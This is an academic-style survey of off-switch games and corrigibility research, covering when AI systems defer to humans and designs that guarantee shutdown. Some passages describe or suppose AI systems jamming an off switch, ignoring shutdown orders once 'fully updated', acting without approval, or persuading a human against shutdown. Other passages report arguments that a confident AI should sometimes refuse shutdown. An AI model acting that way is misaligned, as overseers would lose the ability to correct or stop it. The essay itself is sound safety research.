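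The improvement from 10 to 18 comes from her refusing the bad bookings. These make up 40% of the possibilities and would do her 20 units of harm on average, so refusing them prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. If the time or annoyance of being asked lowered the value to Alice by more than 0.5, Rob would book without asking, whereas in the original case it would still ask even if the loss were almost 8.

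Alice may also answer wrongly. Suppose that with probability *e* she refuses a booking she would have liked or approves one she will regret, and that Rob must do as she says. In the original case, asking is then worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. The value falls as *e* rises because she refuses more good bookings and approves more bad ones.

| What Rob believes booking is worth | Book at once | Ask, if Alice errs with probability *e* | Error rate above which Rob books without asking |
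|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | about 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | about 1.2% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

The 1.2% threshold is Neth's. The other error calculations are new and use the same assumptions. In the last row, Rob already knows what the booking is worth, so Alice's answer gives it no new information. If she never errs, asking makes no difference, and any chance that she errs makes asking worse than not asking.

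When booking looks better than doing nothing, each threshold in the table, the highest error rate Rob will tolerate, is the expected harm from booking divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit. In the original case this is 8 / (8 + 18), or about 31%. If Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between 5 and 15, it is unsure what Alice wants but sees no chance of harm, so it tolerates no error, just as if it knew the value exactly. Rob's uncertainty can therefore lead it to ask a fallible human only if Rob thinks the action might be bad for her.

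### Humans who make mistakes

A flat error rate is a crude model, because people seldom misjudge a matter of life and death as often as a choice between two similar hotels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot proceed with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

If the action makes no difference to the human (*U* = 0), she approves it half the time. The further *U* is from zero, the more often she answers correctly. β measures how error-prone she is, from 0 for a rational human to infinity for one who answers at random.

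With a flat error rate, the confident Rob stopped asking once Alice was wrong more than 1.2% of the time. If her errors follow the formula above, it keeps asking until about 8% of her answers are wrong (again a new calculation, with β at about 6.6), because most of her errors then concern bookings that hardly matter to her. Whether an AI should defer therefore depends on which decisions people get wrong as well as how often they are wrong.

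For a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact formula for the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(*C*)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises as the action becomes more valuable, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgment. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her answers follow *U*. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it for reasons unrelated to *U*. If σ² is zero, only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain has no positive incentive to defer. If μ is zero, the robot has no best guess for her to overrule, and it defers to any human whose answers are better than chance.

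Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human who should not get a veto: a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would struggle to understand a problem with its driving. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The same paper finds that a robot can be too uncertain. In its simulations, a robot plays the game with customers whose tastes vary, after receiving a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot is most useful to them when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. An overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

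*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that beliefs follow a bell curve and that errors follow one particular formula. It shows that, for any distribution of beliefs and any distribution of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the paper's irrational human actively minimizes her own utility, and that real people don't make mistakes this way. Their objection also applies to the flat error rate in the hotel example, since a human who gives the wrong answer with probability *e* is one who minimizes her utility with probability *e*.

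### The necessity result

The original off-switch paper already contained a necessity result. A robot that is certain what the action is worth finds deferring optimal only if the human is rational. Benavoli and colleagues wanted to prove this in a model where the robot actually has to learn what the human prefers. They used a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Their version has four steps:

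1. Chance draws the human's utility function, together with random errors that will affect her choices.
2. She sends the robot a message, which is a record of her choices between pairs of options.
3. The robot uses the message to update its beliefs about her utility. It then compares the status quo with some new act. It can carry out the new act immediately, do nothing, or defer.
4. If the robot defers, she either lets it carry out the new act or switches it off and keeps the status quo.

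In the refund example, the status quo might be the employee's choice to refund the customer at once, and the new act might be the robot's suggestion that the customer return the product first. The robot's payoff is the employee's utility. She is boundedly rational, meaning that she compares the options with a little random noise added to the value of each. The closer the two values are, the more likely she is to pick the worse option.

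Proposition 1 gives the robot's best choice in four cases.

| | The robot is certain of her utility | The robot is uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| **The human is rational** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **The human is boundedly rational** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least that of each alternative |

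The necessity result comes from the case where the robot is certain and the human is fallible. If the robot is sure which option is better for her, it can take that option itself. If it defers, she will sometimes pick the worse option, so the expected payoff is a weighted average of the two options' values. This average is always lower than the higher value, because the two are never exactly equal in the model. Where the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, the proof relies on the fact that the average of the larger of two quantities is at least as large as the larger of their averages. Deferring to a rational human secures the better option every time, while acting alone secures only the option that looks better on average.

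Even when deferring is "never optimal" for a robot that is certain of human goals, the robot can expect to gain almost nothing by acting alone. If one option is better by ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the human's choices, the chance that the human picks the worse one is less than one in a trillion.

Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for each message. Deferring requires an extra exchange, so the penalty breaks the tie in the top left of the table. A robot that is certain now never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra penalty. They advise a human who values her role as supervisor not to penalize the robot for messaging her. The advice is sound within the model, but people don't choose how much interruptions bother them.

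Proposition 3 of the paper covers a human with a different kind of bounded rationality. She chooses correctly whenever two options differ in value by more than some threshold. Below the threshold she can't tell them apart, and the robot counts her failure to decide as a small loss. The paper again concludes that uncertainty is necessary if the robot is not to avoid supervision, but this is broader than what it proves. A robot with no uncertainty does worse by deferring only when the options differ by no more than the threshold. When they differ by more, the human will choose correctly, so deferring is as good as acting alone. Such a robot could therefore leave every important decision to her at no loss, and would have a reason to bypass her only on close calls. If messaging her carried any penalty, the robot would do better to act alone on important decisions too. Still, the strict necessity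 result depends on the human's having some chance of error however large the difference.

### What the theorem covers

Proposition 1 shows that an agent that maximizes its expectation of a fallible human's utility will defer to her only if it is uncertain about that utility. Uncertainty does not guarantee deference, as the example of the more confident Rob showed. The theorem covers only agents that maximize expected utility, not ones that follow a rule like the pensions clerk's. For a different problem, shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues themselves describe a design that gives the instruction to shut down absolute priority over the machine's other tasks.

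Even an agent of this kind could satisfy the theorem's condition while being unsure only about facts, not about the human's goals in the ordinary sense. In the off-switch game, the relevant uncertainty is about *U*, the value of one action to the human. If Rob knows all of Alice's tastes, but only she knows that the hotel is beside a building site, Rob has the same reason to ask her as if it were unsure of her tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in a footnote that, for this reason, a robot that knows the human's utility function may still need an off switch. The utilities in Benavoli and colleagues' model likewise combine what the human believes with what she likes.

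Nor does the theorem say anything about the person's own uncertainty, since her mistakes are only slips in acting on what she knows. (Benavoli and colleagues treat people who cannot rank their options separately.)

In these models, deferring can even conflict with alignment. If Rob is certain that booking is worth 10 to Alice, and is right, booking without asking gives her 10. If he asks and she errs 5% of the time, she gets 9.5 on average. The assistance game's standard is her utility, so by that standard Rob serves her better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, writing that a robot with precise knowledge of a person's preferences should take steps to prevent that person's mistakes.

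The danger is that a machine may be certain and wrong. If Rob is sure that booking is worth 10 when it is really worth −30, it books, and its certainty leaves it no reason to consult the one person who could have corrected it. Benavoli and colleagues note that their conclusion holds whether or not the robot is right, because it depends only on whether the robot is certain. The risk of building a machine with such an error is a good reason to want deference from machines whose beliefs we can't check, but the proof does not supply that reason.

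### From point predictions to neural networks

Benavoli and colleagues conclude from their theorem that designers should not estimate human utility with a model, "such as a neural network", that gives only point predictions. A point prediction is a single best estimate with no measure of how far off it might be.

They tested the idea in 1,000 simulated runs. Each run drew a utility function at random and generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, which served as the human's message. The robot then estimated the utility in four ways. The first used only the most probable utility function. They call this a neural network because they regard it as equivalent to training a network with a penalty for complexity. The second, the Laplace approximation, starts from the same estimate and adds a bell curve of uncertainty around it. The third, expectation propagation, also uses a bell curve but fits it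 differently. The fourth draws samples instead of assuming a bell curve. The robot never deferred when it used the point estimate. With each of the three methods that tracked uncertainty, it deferred in some runs, and its decisions were similar across the three.

The zero for the point estimate is not independent evidence for the theorem, because the proof already shows that a robot that treats one utility function as certain, and knows that the human errs, must find deferring worse in every run. The more informative finding is that an approximation of uncertainty that takes little computation led to much the same decisions as one that takes more. The authors conclude that it is better to be approximately right about uncertainty than to ignore it. However, they report how often the robot chose each action and do not compare how well the simulated humans fared.

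A warning about point predictions doesn't apply to all neural networks. A network represents a function, and its designers can either keep one best setting of its parameters or represent how plausible various settings are. Benavoli and colleagues cite a paper by David MacKay about applying Bayesian methods to neural networks as one of their sources for the Laplace approximation. Engineers can also train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues say in a footnote that by "deterministic" predictions they mean point predictions. Read that way, their warning is correct, and it applies to networks that produce a single estimate, which is how many designers use them.

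A model can also produce probabilities without having the uncertainty that the theorem requires. Suppose a network predicts a 70% chance that the employee will choose a refund over a return. It might calculate this figure from a fixed estimate of how much she values each option and an assumption that she sometimes makes mistakes. The 70% then describes her expected behaviour, and the network represents no uncertainty about which option is better for her. A robot that relied on this network would be in the case where deferring is never optimal.

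## Where those proofs stop holding

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of a person's goals has a reason to defer to her, but the game's assumptions favour deference. The robot values information, the person knows everything the robot knows, and her answer shows what she wants. Her real preferences are among those the robot considers possible, and there is only one decision to make. Several researchers have dropped these assumptions to see whether the robot's uncertainty still leads it to defer.

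### A robot that would rather not know

The case for deferring resembles Good's theorem that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. Let *p*(*e*) be the probability that the agent will receive answer *e*, and let EU(*f* | *e*) be the expected utility of option *f* once it has. The theorem says that

Σ *p*(*e*) · max EU(*f* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*f*)

The left side is the value of hearing the answer and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

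The theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update by the standard rule. Neth describes three kinds of agent that fail one of these conditions and may therefore turn down free information.

One kind of AI gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows. Neth thinks designers might want such an AI, because many people choose this way. Suppose Rob, the AI assistant from the hotel example, now thinks a booking is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and expects her answer to be right 80% of the time. If Rob asks and books only when she approves, it has a 40% chance of gaining 10, a 10% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of making no booking. The average is 3, so an AI that maximizes average value would ask. A risk-averse Rob might instead start from the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied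 by the square of its probability. Asking is then worth −10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3, which is less than the 0 Rob gets by doing nothing. Rob's caution is harmless here, but if acting were the safe option and doing nothing were the gamble, the same Rob would act without asking.

Another kind of agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose Rob is 60% sure Alice wants the room, but has no idea how likely she is to misread the question and give the wrong answer. If the stakes are again 10 and −10, booking is worth 2 on average. Once she answers, however, Rob's probability that she wants the room widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, whether she says yes or no. If Rob judges each option by the worst probability in the range, it will do nothing, whatever she says. Rob can foresee this, so it books without asking.

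The third kind of agent is unsure it will update correctly. The standard updating rule takes so much computation that real machines will at best approximate it, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth reports that if an agent assigns any nonzero probability to breaking the rule, then in some situations maximizing expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

These cases do limited damage to the original theorem. If Alice never errs and Rob must carry out her decision, deferring produces the better of the two results in every possible case. Rob doesn't need probabilities to see that no other choice does better, so it would defer even if it were cautious or had only a range of probabilities. Its doubts about its own updating wouldn't matter either, since Alice's decision takes effect however badly Rob updates. The objection matters when Alice's answer may be wrong, as in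 both examples, or when Rob decides for itself what to do with the answer.

### Answers that mislead

In the second objection, Neth grants that the AI maximizes expected utility and updates perfectly, but not that it can be sure of learning what Alice wants. Rob may mishear her, or she may lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. In the hotel example, a confident Rob stops asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

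This Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it still values learning. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Deferring gives Rob information but takes away the option of booking after she refuses, so a robot can be willing to listen to people without being willing to obey them.

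Neth argues that an AI designed to assume people always mean what they say would do badly wherever people act strategically, as in the board game Diplomacy, so people would be unlikely to use it for critical work.

Neth accepts that Rob may be right not to ask when Alice is more likely to be mistaken than the plan is to be bad, provided that Rob's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob would carry out the plan without asking anyone if its prior were strange enough.

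If people give misleading answers less often as the stakes rise, Rob has more reason to ask about the sky than it would if their error rate were constant. But Rob will ask only if it believes that people are less likely to mislead it when the stakes are high.

### When the AI knows things the human does not

Even a perfectly rational human with an honest answer may lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption that she knows everything it does. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has generated is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs for both of them:

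| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user must decide knowing only her version number. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code, which she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well.

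Neither player makes a mistake here, and the assistant is still unsure whether running the code would help the user. It acts alone on legacy code because handing over the decision would leave what it knows unused. That couldn't happen in the original game, because the robot had no private information.

Enough communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. If the human can report everything instead, the AI never needs to defer.

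Between these extremes, measures that seem sensible can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always consults a user who sees only the first digit. If she can see the full version number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the AI send one additional message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Extra information or communication never lowers the payoff from the best joint plan. It lets the pair identify the good cases more precisely, but the best plan may then require the AI to act alone in some of them.

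The user also learns from being asked, because under the best plan in the first game, the assistant asks only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also find the same odd effects with a user who misses such hints. Giving this user more information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her uninformed.

The assistant that runs legacy code unasked acts correctly by the standard of these games, since it gets the user more of what she values. Garber and colleagues still worry about it because a payoff function may leave out things people care about, and an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize an incomplete function may do harm that the function omits. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in the real world.

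### Obedience against benefit

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) examines the conflict between obeying a person and benefiting her. In its model, a human orders a robot to take some action at each step. She knows her preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot updates its estimate of her preferences and then decides whether to obey.

If such a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, it expects to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless that person is perfectly rational. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. The first robot's entire advantage comes from the times it disobeys.

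The result changes if the robot has a wrong model of what she might want. Suppose it assumes that each extra sip of coffee is worth the same to her, whether that is a little, a lot or less than nothing. Then the best cup is either the largest or the smallest. If she orders a medium, the robot will bring her something else. It may be completely unsure how much she likes coffee, but a medium isn't the best choice under any of the possibilities it considers.

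In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied how many features of an action the robot's model included as possibly important to the human. A robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and the human could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features.

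They also compared the ideal robot, which averages over its uncertainty, with a simpler one that acts on a single best-fitting estimate of her preferences. The simpler robot obeys her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate would. Misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change its behavior, but it may change the ideal robot's. Benavoli and colleagues advise against point predictions, but in their model the robot forms its estimate before deciding whether to hand over a decision. Here the robot hears the order first and fits its estimate to that order. A robot can therefore be obedient at first without representing any uncertainty about her goals.

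### Errors that uncertainty cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a robot can be uncertain, have the right probabilities and still ignore every correction. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences, which only she knows. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as 54.

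The faulty robot is uncertain about her preferences, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time, which reduces her expected payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected payoff. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers instead make the robot obey the button whatever it believes, she can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, for an expected payoff of 0.9.

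Carey says that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior would produce the same failure. In the extreme case, if a robot assigns zero probability to its plan being harmful, no evidence can raise that probability, and the robot will attribute every refusal to human error. The theorems about deference assume that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's preferences given the evidence. Carey argues that to rely on these theorems, designers would need a system that is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is computationally intractable.

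Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its best-fitting estimates would have led it to follow the same orders. If they often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. As far as the robot can tell, it predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it would pass a check based on those predictions. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders forever.

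### Once the AI has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an AI will eventually stop deferring to people even if it learns well. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response from his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Russell's research centre. An uncertain AI is supposed to let people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would do better to observe them until it has learned what they know, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, a shutdown order gives it no new information.

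An AI can reach this point without becoming certain. Russell observed that uncertainty has no effect on what a machine does if no further evidence could reduce it. An Astral Codex Ten post describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about one human preference, the colour, but not about whether people want the paperclips.

Milli and colleagues, from Russell's own group, prove a similar result about obedience. A robot whose estimate of the human's preferences approaches the truth eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. If 70% of her orders are best for her, it will eventually obey about 70% of them.

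Defenders of assistance games can accept this conclusion. They say an AI that knew what people wanted should sometimes refuse to be switched off, just as loving parents don't do everything an angry toddler asks. This is a fair reply for an AI that has learned correctly. But an AI that has finished learning and is wrong will refuse just as firmly, and people may have no way to tell the two apart.

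Russell's own statements suggest another reply, that a machine's uncertainty about people need never end, because their preferences change and old evidence doesn't settle what they want in new situations. But this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep deferring only if it can learn something from a person's answer that it couldn't have predicted. What it learns must also be valuable enough to outweigh the risk that the person is mistaken, and that risk matters more as the AI grows more confident.

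As a practical compromise, Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now and, in the long term, to judge for themselves which orders to follow. It is hard to know when to end the cautious period, because a robot with a serious enough fault could appear ready. Milli and colleagues' theorem covers a long series of orders, but it assumes that no step affects the next. Garber and colleagues study a game that lasts one round, and they cite the problem of fully updated deference as a reason to study longer games.

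### More than one AI

The off-switch game also assumes a single robot. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends it to several agents. In one version, an AI defends a computer network against an attacker. The AI can make one of two moves or ask a human, who knows the payoffs and has seen the attacker's move.

The paper concludes that if the defender is sure the human is rational and on its side, uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make it ask. Strictly, the paper's formulas also require the defender to think that either move might be the better one. The defender gains nothing by asking a human who answers at random, and it never asks one who reliably picks the worse move. To ask, it must therefore believe that it might be wrong about which move is best and that the human is likely to be right. Averaged over many pairs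 of games, the defender tolerates more human error when it is less sure which game it is playing.

However, the AI's uncertainty doesn't have to be about anyone's goals. Under the same formulas, a defender that knows every payoff but can't predict the attacker can still gain by asking the human, because the human has seen the attacker's move.

In another version, two robots are both trying to serve the human. If each robot's best move doesn't depend on what the other does, a more rational supervisor makes both more willing to ask. But if the robots suspect that their interests conflict, a more rational supervisor can make a robot ask *less*. Dable-Heath and colleagues calculated these results for idealized agents and leave open whether agents that learn by trial and error would behave the same way, or would learn to escape the conditions that make them ask.

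### The model and the channel

Uncertainty about a person's goals therefore supports deference only if the machine's model of her includes her real preferences as a possibility and is roughly right about how her choices reflect them. The machine must also receive her judgment accurately and give her the information she needs to judge well.

A better connection or clearer reports might improve the channel, but the model is harder to fix. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three most common models for inferring preferences from behaviour. One assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and the other two allow for some randomness. According to Skalse and Abate, real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the three, so a machine that uses one of them starts with a wrong model. A wrong model doesn't always lead to false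 conclusions about a person's preferences, and they work out mathematically how far her behaviour can depart from each model before it does. Designers could also make the machine unsure which model is right, but it could then choose only among the models they gave it.

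## Designs that defer without being unsure of human goals

The proof that deference requires uncertainty covers machines whose only aim is to maximize a person's utility. Engineers could instead build deference in directly. If such a machine accepted correction without any doubt about what people want, then accepting correction would not require uncertainty about goals, though alignment in some fuller sense still might.

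A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why deference is difficult to build in. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it, the theorem concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The agent has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backward from the end, and cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent treats the button in whatever way leads to the results it prefers, preventing shutdown if it expects to do more good switched on and causing it if it expects to do more good switched off. Thornley also proved, as Benavoli and colleagues summarize, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other.

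The argument does not apply to an agent that values obeying an order to stop for its own sake, or to one that has no preference about how long it runs.

### An order that outranks every task

Rewarding a robot for obeying an order to shut down works only if the reward exceeds the value of the tasks it would abandon. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and each task is worth up to 4. The robot will obey if it has one or two tasks left, but with three it can gain 12 by ignoring the order. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the reward would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no limit. An infinite reward doesn't work either. Infinity plus 4 is the same as infinity plus 1, so an obedient robot would have no reason to prefer a good way of doing its work to a bad one.

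Their solution gives each option two scores, one for whether the robot complied with the order and one for the value of its tasks, and compares the second only when the first is tied. Complying with no tasks done, (1, 0), therefore ranks above disobeying with three tasks done, (0, 12), and would still rank higher if the disobedient robot had done three million. Between two options that both comply, (1, 4) ranks above (1, 1). Mathematicians call such a scale non-Archimedean because no number of small gains on it adds up to a large one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with this utility never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered, never causes one she hasn't ordered, and still chooses sensibly among tasks.

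None of this requires the robot to be unsure about anyone's goals, since it would stop when told even if it knew the exact value of every task. Benavoli and colleagues nevertheless keep the uncertainty and apply their deference results to the second score. Without that uncertainty, the robot would obey an order to stop but would have no reason to ask before acting. People would be protected only from harm that develops slowly enough for someone to notice it and give the order.

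The model also leaves out any influence the robot might have on the order, because the human decides whether to order a shutdown before the robot moves. A robot that could influence her decision might have a reason to talk her out of the order, because it would get the same compliance score for carrying on without an order as for obeying an order to stop, and carrying on would let it finish its tasks.

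Benavoli and colleagues doubt that every rule can go at the top of such a ranking. Driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive. They think an order to shut down is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot stands by to take over from an autopilot. They also advise designers to build in the compliance score instead of having the robot learn it. If the training data recorded people's choices but not whether they had ordered a shutdown, the robot would learn to favour whichever choice was more common, shutting down or staying on, regardless of what anyone told it.

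### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes an AI agent with incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a shorter run and a longer one.

Suppose a robot makes coffee, and there is an even chance that someone will switch it off at noon instead of in the evening. The robot can jam the switch, which reduces the chance of a noon shutdown to 1% but takes time in which it could have made two cups.

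| | Cups if switched off at noon | Cups if switched off in the evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Jam the switch | 8 | 18 | 17.9 |

A robot that maximized the average would jam the switch. A robot of Thornley's kind never compares a noon shutdown with an evening one. It compares 8 cups with 10 for a noon shutdown, and 18 with 20 for an evening one, so jamming is worse in both cases. It leaves the switch alone as long as it also rejects any option that is worse for every length of run.

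The robot has to lack a preference here, which is not the same as being indifferent. If it were indifferent between a noon run with 10 cups and an evening run with either 18 or 20, it would also have to be indifferent between 18 cups and 20, so it would have no reason to make more coffee.

This robot assigns probabilities to when someone will press the switch, not to what anyone wants. Its deference is also limited. If jamming the switch had no downside, the robot would have no reason either to jam it or to leave it alone, so designers would have to make sure that resisting always has some downside for the robot. The robot could also go on making coffee that nobody wanted until someone switched it off, because its preferences about shutdown would make it correctable without making it aligned.

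### Five utilities in order of priority

The most detailed design of this kind comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It uses the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation, and lets the assistant send messages as well. The assistant has five separate utilities:

| Priority | Utility | How it scores |
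|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, less if that changes |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if a range of other aims stay as achievable as before, down to −1 if they don't |
| 5 | The task | The value of the result, between −*B* and *B* |

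The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, although Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic. A weighted sum can produce the same choices as a strict ranking if each score has a limit and the weights are far enough apart. For example, suppose the task score is between −1 and 1 and the impact score is either 0 or −1. The weights 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that waits gets at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task, while an assistant that acts alone gets at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3.

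The proof of Nayebi's single-step theorem generalizes this arithmetic. If a strategy sometimes acts alone or switches itself off, replacing that move with waiting raises its score, so every optimal strategy always waits. Similar replacements show that an optimal assistant never lies and never has more impact than it needs to. It also leaves the switch alone, and it puts all of these requirements before the task.

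The assistant has beliefs about the state of the world, but it treats the value of the task as a known function of that state. Nayebi suggests that for a language model this function could be the ordinary reward model that developers train on people's ratings, with no measure of its possible error. A machine that only maximizes its estimate of the human's utility gains nothing from asking a fallible human if it has only a point estimate like this one. This assistant still asks, because it gets a reward for asking that is separate from the task.

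The hotel example shows how this could help. Suppose Rob is certain that a booking is worth 10 to Alice, who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If Rob is right, asking reduces her expected gain by 0.5. But if the booking is really worth −30, asking reduces her expected loss from 30 to 1.5. If these are the only two possibilities, asking is the better policy as long as Rob is wrong more than about 1.7% of the time. Rob can't take this risk into account because it has no doubts, but its designers, who are unsure whether Rob is right, can do so by building in the deference.

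Guaranteed deference leaves the user worse off when communication is poor. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always asking gives the user a lower payoff than the best plan, unless the assistant can tell her which type of code it has. Nayebi notes that in his design, unlike theirs, giving the human more information never makes the assistant defer less.

A real assistant would have to learn its five utilities from data. Nayebi proves that small errors cause only a small risk of failure, where failure means acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact. With the weights above, if the learned total is never off by more than 0.01 and the assistant's planning falls short by at most 0.01, the risk is at most about 8%. But the limit on learning error must hold in every possible situation, including ones unlike anything in the training data. Nayebi regards ensuring this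 as the main remaining problem.

The guarantee is also harder to extend to many steps. Nayebi finds that raising the weight on deference is enough only if rewards at each step count for less than half as much as those at the step before. An assistant that plans far ahead needs a further fix because the gains from many future steps can add up to more than any fixed weight, which is the problem Benavoli and colleagues identified with finite rewards for obedience. Nayebi suggests capping the assistant's rewards.

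### Correctable but not beneficial

Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. In one of his examples, the assistant's action is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1. A fully correctable assistant proposes the action, tells the truth and waits, but the human approves everything and gets −2. In another example, the action is worth slightly more than 0 and shutting down is worth 0. An assistant that disables its off switch and acts without asking benefits the human, although she could not have stopped it.

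A design like Nayebi's therefore shows that a machine can accept correction without being unsure about human goals. This doesn't refute the claim that a machine must be unsure about those goals to do what people want, because in Nayebi's first example the assistant did everything the design requires and still made the human worse off.

Nayebi concludes that, under two assumptions, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The first is that the human is vigilant, meaning she stops the assistant whenever she expects shutting down to be better, given what she has seen and what it has told her. The second is that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. He relies on a result from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which uses the same standard to decide whether an agent has solved a shutdown problem. The standard is low for alignment because, if shutting down is worth zero,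 an assistant meets it even when the human refuses everything it proposes.

Vigilance also leaves most of the work to the human, who has to judge every proposal. The assistant can safely be certain and wrong about her goals only because she catches its mistakes. In a game with one round, asking her has no downside. But if an assistant asked before each of several hundred actions a day, she would probably start approving them without reading, like the careless human in Nayebi's example.

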